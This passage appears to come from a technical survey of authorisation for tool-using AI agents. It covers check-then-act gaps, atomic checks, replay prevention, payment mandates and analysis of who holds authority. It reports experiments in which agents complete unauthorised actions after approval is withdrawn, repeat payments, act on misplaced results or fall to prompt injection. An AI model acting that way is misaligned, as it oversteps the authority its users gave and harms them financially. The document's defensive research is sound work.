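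In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) present what they describe as the first study of these gaps in agents. They examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo for cases where one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed, and found that 56 of the tasks could contain such a gap. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans.

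Combining two tool calls into one, so that the model doesn't run between them, worked better. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, though another program can still change the data in that time. All three measures together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and it may count only those that the detector noticed. The study didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the gaps.

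### Making the check and the payment one step

Closing the gap completely requires an atomic check, in which the sink checks the permission and acts on it in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The bank locks the record of the tenant's approval, confirms that it is active, moves the money and releases the lock. If she withdraws her approval before the lock, the bank refuses the payment. If her withdrawal of approval arrives during the lock, it has to wait, and the bank can then tell her that the payment has already gone.

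*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) uses file editing to explain why weaker checks fail. An agent reads a file and asks for permission to change it. While the request is waiting, another session gets approval and saves a newer version. Somebody then approves the original request, which would overwrite the newer version. Checking for revocation doesn't catch this, because nobody has revoked the permission. Comparing version numbers just before writing can still miss a save that happens between the comparison and the write, so the comparison has to be part of the write itself.

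For an atomic check, the sink must be able to lock the approval's current status, have access to every other fact that the permission depends on, and be the only route to the action. A bank could do this for approvals that it stores itself, but it can't lock a record in the assistant company's database.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested several defences in a setting where one service held the approvals and another held the records that an agent wanted to update. The record itself stayed the same, and only the approval changed:

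| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Update goes through | Update goes through |
| Confirm atomically that the record hasn't changed | Update goes through | Update goes through |
| Ask both services again just before writing | Refused | Update goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

A reservation is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The approval service confirms that the approval is active and then issues the reservation. The sink uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. This works across two organisations because the sink only has to lock its own record of the reservation.

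The price is that the reservation can outlive the approval. Let *τ* be its lifetime, and suppose that each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time. The approval service's clock may be *ε* fast, which sets the expiry time *ε* too late, and the sink's clock may be *ε* slow, which adds the same again. The sink may therefore accept the reservation for up to

*τ + 2ε*

after the approval service issues it. With a five-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the tenant's withdrawal could take six seconds to have an effect, compared with 62 in the timeline. In the tests in the table, every withdrawal came before the approval service had issued the reservation. A withdrawal after that point has no effect until the reservation runs out.

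A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but makes reservations expire before the sink can use them. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, but about 96% did when each had its own program and a separate record to update, and nearly all did within 300 milliseconds. The whole process took about 50 milliseconds when requests came one at a time.

### One complete justification

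Santos-Grueiro calls his approach commit-time authorisation, because the sink decides at the moment when the action becomes permanent. A justification for the action has five parts:

| Part | In the rent example |
|---|---|
| Grant | The tenant's approval is active and covers this exact payment |
| Premises | The landlord's saved details haven't changed since she approved |
| Dependencies | Any step that the payment has to wait for, such as a fraud check, is complete |
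| Binding | The payment about to run is the one in the approval |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this run of the assistant |

All five must come from the same justification. Suppose the tenant gives approval A when the landlord's saved details are at version 7. The details change to version 8, and she gives approval B for the new version. She then withdraws B but forgets about A. A poorly designed gate checks for an active approval and finds A. It then checks for an approval that matches the current details and finds the version number recorded with B. Both facts are true, but she has no active approval for a payment to the new details.

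In logical notation, where *J* is a justification, the careless gate checks

*∀ part ∃ J: the part is valid in J*

and the correct gate checks

*∃ J ∀ part: the part is valid in J*

To prevent the mix-up, every signed fact must identify the justification it belongs to. The tenant can still hold two approvals for the same payment, and if she withdraws one, the other is sufficient.

Santos-Grueiro proved properties of the design in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The main theorem is that every action in the sink's log had a complete, valid justification at the moment it took effect. It assumes that every action goes through the sink and that the check and the action are one step. He also constructed cases in which the guarantee fails, such as when a write bypasses the sink or a policy leaves out an important fact. The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python programs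 he tested. The strongest result rules out mix-ups like the one with approvals A and B, but his two prototypes that split approvals and records between services don't meet one of its conditions.

### Failures in real products and in tests

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved a script and somebody rewrote it before it ran, or the operator tightened the rules while an approved action was waiting. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, one product showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments.

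Better freshness checks would therefore have prevented fewer than a third of these failures. Preventing the rest would have required the exact description of the action that a canonical record provides. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and the collection was not designed to measure how common such flaws are.

He also tested whether models notice when a permission changes. Five models each carried out 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. The table shows the number of runs in which the model completed the task by taking an action that was no longer authorised.

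| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety system refused some of the requests. The three most capable models almost always obeyed a notice. Without a notice, they often failed to check the status, even when they had a tool for checking it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

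Some of the failures with no signal were unavoidable because the model could not find out that the owner had withdrawn approval, which is a reason to put the check at the sink. Notices help, but an approval can always become invalid after the model last checks it. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice column happened because it sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive.

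Ordinary measures of an agent's performance can miss these failures. In three customer-service tasks from the public benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent acted. Without a check at the sink, four of the models made the unauthorised change every time. The benchmark's scorer still gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

A refusal at the sink doesn't have to end the task. In coding tests, agents tried to publish a software fix after losing permission to release it to customers. When nothing checked whether the permission was still valid, the three most capable models released the fix to customers in all 12 runs. With the check, they never released it to customers, and in 11 of 12 runs they released it to a test site for which they had separate approval. Their instructions had mentioned this option.

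### Which facts must still match

An atomic check protects only the facts that it covers. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, examined which ones a sink should compare. When the gate approves an action *a*, it computes a code

*MAC(a, π(z), n)*

using a secret key. Here *z* is everything the system knows about the permission, *π(z)* is the selection of facts that must stay the same, and *n* is a nonce. The selection includes the user, the agent, the limits on what the user has delegated, and the version of the policy. When the action is about to take effect, the sink looks up the current facts and compares them with those in the code. It also checks separately that nobody has revoked the permission.

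Shu took 10,302 proposed actions from AgentDojo runs and used a program to simulate changes after approval. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid and left the other 5,899 valid.

| What the sink compared | Invalid actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it relied on the earlier check | 4,403 |
| The action only | 2,665 |
| The permission only | 1,719 |
| Both | 0 |

All four versions carried out every valid action, but requiring too many facts to match can make the sink refuse legitimate ones. This happened in an earlier version that also required the permission's internal identification number to match, because the software sometimes issued an equivalent permission under a new number.

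Choosing too few facts to check is more dangerous than choosing too many. Shu ran the system on the 2,560 attacks that Zheng and Yang built to test Continuity. The system allowed 25% of them, while Continuity allowed none. The failures mostly involved facts Shu had not selected, such as where data had come from or which program had altered it on the way.

A freshness check also doesn't stop a bad action if its circumstances haven't changed. A payment to the fraudster passes the check if the tenant's rules permit it at noon and still permit it at 12:01. AgentDojo's prompt injection attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time both with and without Shu's check.

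### Facts that drift

Some facts change gradually. The tenant's bank balance might cover the rent when the gate checks it but not a few hours later, even if nobody has withdrawn anything. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied approvals that depend on such facts by simulating five systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. One is a wireless network that must keep its rate of lost data below 10%.

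They measure an approval's age from the moment when the system observed the facts. If the gate reads the balance at 12:00 and a slow reviewer approves the payment at 12:03, the approval is already three minutes old. They then estimate how long an approval will last:

*δ = min(δ_max, m / v)*

Here *m* is the distance between the current value and the limit, *v* is a running average of how fast the value has been changing, and *δ_max* is a maximum lifetime. If the tenant has $900 and needs $500 for the rent, *m* is $400. If her balance has been changing by about $50 an hour, the approval should last eight hours. After that, the system rejects the approval and falls back on a safe default.

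After a delay of eight simulation steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that had been correct were no longer valid, depending on the system. Using the estimated lifetimes reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. A fixed rule made the approvals in this test, so that the reviewer's mistakes wouldn't affect the result. Shraga and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with a language model as the reviewer. In a separate check of four language models on the wireless network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were invalid by the time of use, but some had been wrong from the start.

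A gate can also reduce expired approvals by rejecting nearly everything, so its effect on performance matters. The paper reports this effect only for the wireless network, where the estimated lifetimes removed all expired approvals without lowering the performance score of −960. A fixed deadline for every approval lowered the score to −1,200.

The estimate is reliable only when change is gradual. A $450 bill could leave the tenant short minutes after she was estimated to have eight hours left. Withdrawing an approval is also a sudden change, so this method can't replace checking the approval's current status.

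### Where the gap stays open

Many sinks can't check a permission and act on it in one atomic step. An email server sends whatever it receives from a logged-in user, and few banks will consult an outside approval service in the middle of a transfer. A broker can make the last check itself and send the request immediately, so that a withdrawal of permission is missed only if it comes while the request is in transit. For actions that can wait, the broker could also hold the request for a minute, during which it can still be cancelled if the permission is withdrawn.

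The service that records whether a permission is still valid may be unreachable. If the gate blocks the payment, the rent is late. If it relies on the last answer it received, the tenant's withdrawal has no effect until the outage ends. A lease, which lets the gate rely on an answer for a fixed time, limits both problems, but its length sets both limits. A ten-minute lease keeps payments working through a ten-minute outage, but also lets a payment go through up to ten minutes after the tenant withdraws her approval.

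Other facts change without any computer recording it. The landlord might sell the flat and leave his old account open. The saved details would stay at version 7, the approval would stay active, and an atomic check of both would pass. The designer can add a fact to the check only if they think of it and find a service that tracks it. For the rest, the best protection may be to ask the tenant again after a set time, even if nothing appears to have changed.

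Asking for approval again has drawbacks too, especially when the check is too broad. Each time Santos-Grueiro sent 16 simultaneous requests to change the same record, only one succeeded, because it raised the version number and made the other 15 out of date. An agent can cause the same problem for itself. All five models put two approved changes to one record in a single message, and the change that ran first invalidated the approval for the other. If an approval depended on everything about the tenant's bank account, paying the rent would cancel her approval for the electricity bill.

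Narrower checks avoid much of this. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking a counter for the whole service blocked all nine harmless actions, while checking only the relevant facts allowed all nine and still blocked the six harmful ones. When a new charge appears on the tenant's account, the gate should recheck the balance, which takes milliseconds. The gate needs to interrupt her only if the payee, the amount or something else she was shown has changed.

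## Stopping one permission from being used twice

A lost confirmation can make the tenant pay her rent twice, as the first section described, and single-use tokens don't prevent it. Suppose the bank accepts the first token and moves the $500, but the assistant never gets the confirmation and asks to pay again. The approval is still active and the landlord's details haven't changed, so the gate issues a second token. The bank accepts that one too, and the tenant has paid $1,000.

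Nobody used a token twice, and both payments matched what she approved. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay, which means issuing, accepting or carrying out one permission more times than it allows.

| | Replay of an old token | Semantic replay with new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank receives | The same token twice | A different token each time |
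| Usual cause | Someone copies a message, or the network delivers it twice | An agent retries, replans or restarts |
| Does a list of used tokens stop it? | Yes | No |

Tests of single-use grants can miss cases where separate grants are issued for the same payment. The EBL-Core trials described earlier tested many requests competing for one grant, but didn't cover this case.

### How often agents ask again

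Xu and colleagues gave three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes. Each action could end in any of four kinds of uncertainty, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 39.8% of runs, the agent made an equivalent call again.

| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated call |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58.0% |
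| The call timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| Another agent took over, or the agent restarted | 24.0% |

The rate for each model family was between 36% and 44%, so a system can't rely on the agent to avoid repeating a payment. Because every run included an uncertain outcome, these figures don't measure how often agents repeat payments in ordinary use. A system that tracked only which tokens had been used issued a new token for every repeated request.

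Retrying a payment is often reasonable because the first attempt may have failed, and an agent that never retried would sometimes leave the rent unpaid. Making the second request harmless is better than forbidding it.

### Counting the permission instead of the token

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps a lasting record of each permission and treats tokens as copies of it. It identifies a permission by three things:

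*α = (σ, e, b)*

Here *σ* is the canonical action, including the user and every argument, and the confirmation event *e* is the occasion when the tenant approved it. The budget *b* is the number of times the action may happen, which is 1 for one month's rent.

The identity leaves out the requesting agent, the session, and the policy version. CapLease checks these details too, but changing them doesn't create a new permission. A restarted assistant therefore gets the existing record instead of another $500 to spend.

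The payment then goes through these steps:

1. **Issued.** CapLease checks that the tenant's confirmation covers this action and creates a record. The database allows only one record for each pair of *σ* and *e*, so a repeated request returns the same one.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the payment, CapLease changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in one atomic step. If several copies of the assistant try at once, only one succeeds. CapLease also creates an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeat.
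3. **Sent.** The harness sends the payment to the bank with the key.
4. **Committed.** The bank returns a receipt containing the key. CapLease checks it and marks the record "committed".

The key is

*k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)*

where *H* is a hash function, *ν* is the record's number, *j* says which of the permitted uses this is, and ‖ joins the values together. None of them changes when the agent tries again, so the key stays the same.

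If the confirmation gets lost, the record remains at "prepared" and CapLease resends the payment with the same key. If the bank has already made the payment, it finds it by that key and returns the original result. If the first request never arrived, the bank makes the payment now. The harness doesn't need to check which of these happened. The tenant can withdraw her approval only while the record is at "issued", because after that the money may already have moved.

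If the tenant's phone resends the same approval after a network fault, it must use the same confirmation event *e*, or one decision will produce two permissions. If the assistant instead sends a new prompt asking her to approve "$500 to landlord" again, she may assume that the first payment failed and tap yes. CapLease would have to treat this as a new permission, because people sometimes want to make the same payment twice. The prompt should therefore tell her that an identical payment may already have gone through.

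### What the bank has to do

Xu and colleagues set three limits on each permission:

| Bound | What it counts | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| *N_issue ≤ b* | Uses that the system makes available | One record for each action and confirmation |
| *N_admit ≤ b* | Uses that it allows to start | The atomic step from "issued" to "prepared" |
| *N_effect ≤ b* | Payments that actually happen | The bank's recognition of the key |

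If the bank ignores the key, the third bound fails. CapLease's database and the bank's ledger generally can't be updated in one atomic step, so there is a moment after the bank pays when CapLease has no record of the payment. A retry during that moment pays the landlord again, even though CapLease has issued and started only one use. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a test service that ignored keys.

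When the service recognised keys, CapLease produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted its processes at 12 different points. If a bank doesn't support keys, the harness could search the tenant's recent payments before trying again. This search is a weaker safeguard because it may miss a payment still in progress.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody rolls the database back. If an operator restores a backup from before the rent payment, CapLease loses its record of the payment and may issue the permission again.

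### Why an ordinary ledger did equally well

CapLease gives the harness a signed document listing the permission's terms. To test whether the document mattered, Xu and colleagues built a second version, Server Ledger. It keeps the same records and follows the same steps, but the harness gets only a reference number and asks the server to check each operation.

They compared both versions with other controls on 282 workflows. In SUDP, one of these controls, each single-use grant is tied to an exact operation, much like the grants in the section on gates.

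| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used permission | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease without a check on the original permission | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with that check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger with that check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of attempts that got through. Progent did badly in the last two columns because its rules cover which actions an agent may take, but not how many times it may take them. SUDP always refused a used grant, but it also always issued a new one for the same permission.

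Server Ledger matched CapLease on every measure, so the protection comes from the lasting record and the atomic steps, not from the token's design. An operator can get this protection from an ordinary transactional database with a uniqueness rule. CapLease's signed document may still help when separate components need to read the terms, but it doesn't make replay harder. The issue, prepare and commit steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

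The third row shows that counting uses does not replace checking permission. The count also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. When the experimenters mislabelled tools that make changes as read-only, unsafe actions went through in 97% of 9,584 test cases.

Agents also need to know why the system refused them. On 100 tasks under attack, they safely finished 9 without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to replan. KAIJU, described earlier, instead hides refusals to make its rules harder to probe. Telling an agent that a payment has already gone through seems worth the small risk of revealing a rule, since an agent that gets no explanation has a reason to keep trying.

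### When two calls are the same action

Stopping reuse depends on recognising a repeated action. One call might specify "$500 to landlord" and the next "500.00 USD to the account ending 2093". If the software treats these as different actions, its record of the first call won't block the second. If it matches calls too loosely, it may treat the tenant's deposit and her rent as the same payment because both send $500 to the same person.

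Xu and colleagues tested this on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that didn't. Rules written for each tool cut the number of equivalent pairs the software failed to recognize from 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). The software never mistook two different actions for the same one, but with only 324 such pairs tested, the true rate of that error could still be close to 1%.

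Treating two different actions as the same may block a payment the tenant wants, or let permission for one cover the other. Failing to recognize a reworded call as a repeat doesn't immediately cause a second payment in CapLease, because the call no longer matches what the tenant approved. The harness would have to request her approval again, and she might give it. CapLease rejects any call that it can't resolve to a single meaning.

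A permission with a larger budget can still allow the same payment twice. Suppose the tenant approves 12 rent payments at once, so *b* is 12. If the assistant pays October's rent twice, it has used two of the 12, and all three bounds still hold. Twelve separate permissions, each for a specific month, would prevent this.

### Old results that prompt new actions

An agent can also repeat an action because it receives an old tool result. Suppose the assistant looks up the rent, learns that October is unpaid, and pays it. The harness then crashes and restores a saved copy of the session, including the lookup result. The result was accurate when the bank produced it, but if the assistant acts on it again, it will pay October's rent twice.

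*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a genuine, unaltered result reaches an agent in the wrong context. In one example, an agent checks the status of order 1837. The result then appears in a separate task to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead. The benchmark also covers results that are out of date, repeat a completed action, or arrive in the wrong order.

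Researchers tested eight models with three agent frameworks. When a result from one task appeared in another, agents left the wrong final state in 64.9% of trials on average. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the choice of framework made little difference. The researchers misplaced the results deliberately, so the figures measure how models respond to such faults, not how often the faults occur. Real software has had similar faults, such as a flaw in a Model Context Protocol software kit that could send a correct response to the wrong client.

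In a file-sharing test, Qwen3.8-Max never accepted a result about the wrong object, but it failed every time the result concerned the right object and was out of date, already used or out of order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 resisted planted instructions in a matched prompt-injection test but still acted on replayed results, which contain no instruction to reject.

Zhi and colleagues tried three defences outside the model:

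| Defence | How it works | When it stops the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Call-ID binding | Each result carries the number of the call that produced it, and must match a call that is waiting for an answer | Before the model reads the result |
| One-shot ticket | Each result can support only one action that changes something | When the model tries to act |
| World-state epoch | Each result carries the version of the object it describes, and expires when the object changes | When the model tries to act |

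In tests by Zhi and colleagues, all three prevented every wrong final state without blocking legitimate actions, but the tests covered only one model, GPT-5.5, on one framework and two kinds of task. A simpler check that compared only the object's identity failed every time on repeated actions.

One-shot tickets, like single-use payment tokens, can't prevent a duplicate payment if the assistant can get a second one. If it looks up the rent again before the bank updates its records, it gets a new result with a new ticket, which could allow a second payment. The payment itself therefore still needs a lasting record and an idempotency key.

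### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses repeated use in a design meant for the whole payments industry. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* (April 2026), uses signed permissions called mandates. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can move the payment to a different purchase.

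Suppose the landlord uses a letting agency that takes rent by card. If the tenant is present, she approves "closed" mandates for one exact payment. If she wants the assistant to pay while she is away, she approves "open" mandates that set limits:

1. The tenant approves open mandates that name the agency, the maximum amount and the assistant's public key.
2. When the rent is due, the agency signs a checkout for $500.
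3. The assistant signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the open and closed Payment Mandates and issues a payment token. The agency checks the Checkout Mandates.

The open mandate contains the tenant's permission, and each closed mandate is one use of it. Signing a second closed mandate for the same month's rent would be semantic replay. AP2 prohibits the shopping agent from presenting another mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed. If the receipt is lost, an agent that obeys the rule waits. But the rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats an agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. The operator should therefore enforce the rule in ordinary code.

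AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a constraint on how an agent may reuse a mandate, such as once a month for up to 12 payments. A second payment in October would break this limit. Checking for that requires a record of earlier payments under the same open mandate, the kind of lasting record CapLease keeps.

Version 0.1 had weaker protection. It didn't require merchants or payment companies to reject a mandate they had already accepted, according to Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. The eBay team added a verifier between the agent and the merchant. It checks that the mandate belongs to this task, agent and merchant, then records the mandate's nonce in one atomic step and refuses any later request with the same nonce. In simulations, it stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions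 a second. A comparison verifier without either check stopped none of the attacks.

That design handles a copied mandate but not the lost confirmation. When the assistant retries, the verifier rejects the used nonce without reporting whether the merchant took the money. If the assistant then obtains a new mandate, it gets a new nonce, and the second payment goes through. With an idempotency key, the retry would have returned the result of the first payment.

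Version 0.2 added defences against replay, but in *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) still list repeated use of one open mandate among 48 threats to that version. They rate the risk as medium, at 6.3 out of 10 when one agent reuses the mandate in sequence and 6.7 when several agents use it at once. They found no complete public deployment to test and built their own, so there is little evidence of how well real payment companies will enforce the limits.

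Their demonstrations concentrate on higher-rated threats, such as a merchant that gets too much authority written into the mandate before the user signs it. In one, a user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant writes in its catalogue that checkout may need some headroom, and the user ends up approving a limit of $80. Counting how often the mandate is used doesn't protect her, because the merchant can charge more than $50 in a single use.

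When an open mandate allows several merchants, a count kept separately by each merchant can miss a repeat purchase. If two copies of an agent each buy the same shoes from a different shop, each shop sees one valid purchase. The credential provider sees both payment requests and can refuse the second. But if the mandate allows cards from two providers, each may see only one request, so the providers would need to share a record.

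## Finding out who can make an action happen

Someone can change each of the controls described so far. An operator can make a used permission valid again by restoring an old backup, and an administrator who can add an approver can get any payment approved. Wu and colleagues offer a method for finding out who holds execution authority. It treats a software update or a password reset as a possible step toward a payment, just like the tenant's tap on "approve".

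### Listing every route

The method has five main steps:

1. Name one specific action, such as moving $500 from the tenant's account to her landlord's for October.
2. List every route to it, including routes that use updates, key recovery, emergency overrides or maintenance access.
3. For each route, write down everything it needs, including each decision by someone who could refuse.
4. Replace each item with the trust domain that controls it. Components belong to one trust domain if they share an administrator, keys or a way of being compromised.
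5. Count each domain once, and find the smallest sets that cover a whole route.

Write *Req(w)* for the set of domains that route *w* needs. A coalition *X* is any set of trust domains. It is sufficient for action *a* if

*EA(X, a) ⟺ there is a route w to a with Req(w) ⊆ X*

Whoever controls the domains in *X* can make the action happen without a decision from anyone else. This doesn't require a conspiracy, since one attacker who has broken into two computers controls both.

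A sufficient coalition stays sufficient when it gains members, so the smallest ones are the most informative. A coalition is minimal if

*MinimalEA(X, a) ⟺ EA(X, a), and EA(Y, a) is false for every Y ⊊ X*

In words, *X* can make the action happen, but no smaller set within it can.

### Who can pay the rent

Suppose the assistant's harness runs on a computer called the host. The bank pays only if the host has signed the request and the gate has attached a grant. The gate issues a grant only after the tenant approves the payment on her phone. An administrator at the company behind the assistant can install new versions of the gate, with any policy, and enrol new approver keys.

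| Route | What happens | Domains needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The host requests the payment, the gate permits it, the tenant approves it and the bank pays | Host, gate, phone, bank |
| Administrator's changes | The administrator installs a permissive gate and enrols her own key as the tenant's | Host, administrator, bank |
| Stored password | The host makes the same changes using the administrator's password | Host, bank |

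The administrator replaces both the gate and the phone in the coalition. The phone is no longer needed because her key now produces the approvals. The gate still runs, but it no longer counts as a separate member because she controls the whole program that makes its decisions. If she could edit only the rules, while another company ran the gate and could still refuse, the gate would remain in the coalition.

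Without the stored password, the system has two minimal coalitions, {host, gate, phone, bank} and {host, administrator, bank}. Saving the password on the host makes {host, bank} sufficient. Both earlier coalitions contain that pair, so neither is minimal any longer. A diagram of the system would look the same, with the gate and the phone still in place.

This example excludes the bank employee who can edit the ledger directly. Including her would make the bank sufficient by itself, so no larger coalition containing the bank would be minimal. The analyst has to state exclusions like this because the answer depends on them.

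Deleting the password removes the worst route. The bank could also hold the tenant's public key and check her approval itself. The administrator could still replace the gate, but the bank would not accept a key she enrolled there, so every route in the table would need the tenant's phone. The bank's procedure for customers who lose their phones would then need the same scrutiny.

*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) identifies two more powers that belong on such a list. One is choosing which rules the gate receives. If somebody supplies the company's $1,000 limit but leaves out the rule about saved payees, a correctly working gate will allow a $500 payment to a stranger. The other is changing the list of approvers. The existing approvers should authorise any change, because otherwise a new approver could help approve her own appointment.

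### Counting controllers instead of components

If one administrator controls both the gate and the service that records approvals, the two count as one domain. An attacker who takes over that administrator's account gains control of both, even if they run on separate machines.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of an agent that transfers money, both with the same four main components and the same ordinary route. In the first version, a single party controls everything from the agent to the ledger interface, so the transfer needs only one domain. In the second, an independent party controls the final check and the ledger interface, including their updates and recovery, so the transfer needs two. A company payment that requires two of three approvers can have the same weakness as the first version if one help desk can reset all three approvers' passwords, because the help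 desk can then supply both approvals.

A domain can also belong to every minimal coalition and still provide little protection. In another of their examples, a signature requires both a client and a hardware security module, a device that guards signing keys. In one version, the device accepts any request with the right credentials and approvals, and the client supplies all of them. Similarly, if the bank in {host, bank} automatically pays every request with a valid signature and grant, a thief who takes over the host can get the money without attacking the bank.

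Wu and colleagues therefore test separately whether a check is independent of the people whose requests it is meant to restrict:

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Can they change its rules? | The host can add an account to the tenant's saved payees |
| Can they supply everything it accepts? | The host produces both the login record and the approval |
| Can they switch it off and still get the action done? | A setting on the host makes the gate allow every payment |
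| Does any route avoid it? | A browser on the host is logged in to the bank's website |

They also examine who controls the records. A company that can make a payment, delete every record of a refusal and declare its own log official also controls the accepted account of what happened. An independent log would fix that, but the company could still make the payment.

### A company analyses its own device

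The most detailed case concerns a device made by Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which employs all three researchers and funded the work. The action is signing one particular message with a key held in a secure chip. The ordinary route to that signature requires five domains: a Linux computer that sends the command, the user's signature, an online service's signature, a checking component called the Arbiter, and the security module that signs.

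The Arbiter verifies the two signatures using the public keys in stored certificates. In the firmware that Wu and colleagues inspected, the Linux computer can overwrite those certificates, and the researchers found no separate approval step. Someone who controls the Linux computer could install certificates for their own keys and produce both signatures. That route needs three domains: the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the security module.

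Wu and colleagues conclude that the Linux computer can't complete the signing alone, because the other two components have to do their part. But they find that it can supply everything the Arbiter needs to accept a request. If the security module signs whatever the Arbiter forwards, an attacker may need to compromise only one machine, so the term "three domains" may overstate the design's security.

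Wu and colleagues assumed that the Arbiter and the security module had independent controllers, but didn't establish who controls their updates and recovery. They also couldn't determine whether every route in the finished product passes through the Arbiter. Someone with physical access and valid internal credentials might bypass it through the link to the security module.

The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, the firmware isn't public, and nobody has independently reproduced the result. The company has an interest in the subject, though it reports an unflattering finding about its own design. The other cases are constructed examples. Wu and colleagues didn't record how long the analysis took, so it's unclear how much time a large system would need. The method can't find a route that nobody has thought to list, but it is useful because it makes people look for update and recovery powers,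 which an ordinary permission review can miss.

### Who should hold the authority

The method shows who has execution authority, but not who should have it. The table compares the candidates in four situations, using the rent payment as the example where possible.

| Who decides | Deceived model | Careless user | Compromised operator | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | She can refuse if she recognises the wrong payee | Bad payments go through | Her approval protects her if the bank verifies it directly | She may be unreachable |
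| Operator | Its rules can block an unknown payee | Its limits still apply | Every customer is exposed | Staff can act, but a fraudster may fool them |
| Service owner | The bank can refuse, but can't see the fraudulent email | The bank's limits still apply | The bank's own checks still work | The bank can freeze the account quickly |
| Independent institution | It can expose a false fact that it checks | It still checks that fact | The operator can't forge its signature | It may be too slow |
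| Split | The payment must pass several checks | The other checks remain | It holds if the operator can't replace the other members | Any member can stop the payment, but one absence can delay it |
| Model, for small reversible actions | It makes mistakes that people can undo | She may notice too late | The operator can widen the list of permitted actions | It can act immediately |

The user has the best claim to decide, because the money is hers and only she knows what she meant. But she may not pay enough attention to what she approves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the effect clear, for example because it showed the command to run a script but not what the script would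 do. The reports don't include mistakes that users caught, so they can't show how often review works.

A careful user can also approve a harmful action if she sees only one step of a longer task. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant history. Adding a summary of the likely consequence was associated with a further reduction, though the estimate was very uncertain. Reviewers with the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, and the study didn't test whether they would notice a wrong summary. Whoever controls the summary gains influence over the decision. Fatmi adds that people are too slow to review every action an agent takes.

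The operator can see more of the session than anyone else. It can also respond to a new kind of fraud by changing the rules for all its customers at once. That power also means that one compromised administrator account could expose every customer. The operator has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, which may conflict with a customer's interest in careful checks.

The bank, as the service owner, is in a strong position because the payment can't happen without it. Of the common arrangements, Surapani and colleagues regard checks at the service as the closest to complete mediation, but the service needs reliable information about both the agent and the user. They point out that getting this information requires agents, identity providers and services to adopt common standards.

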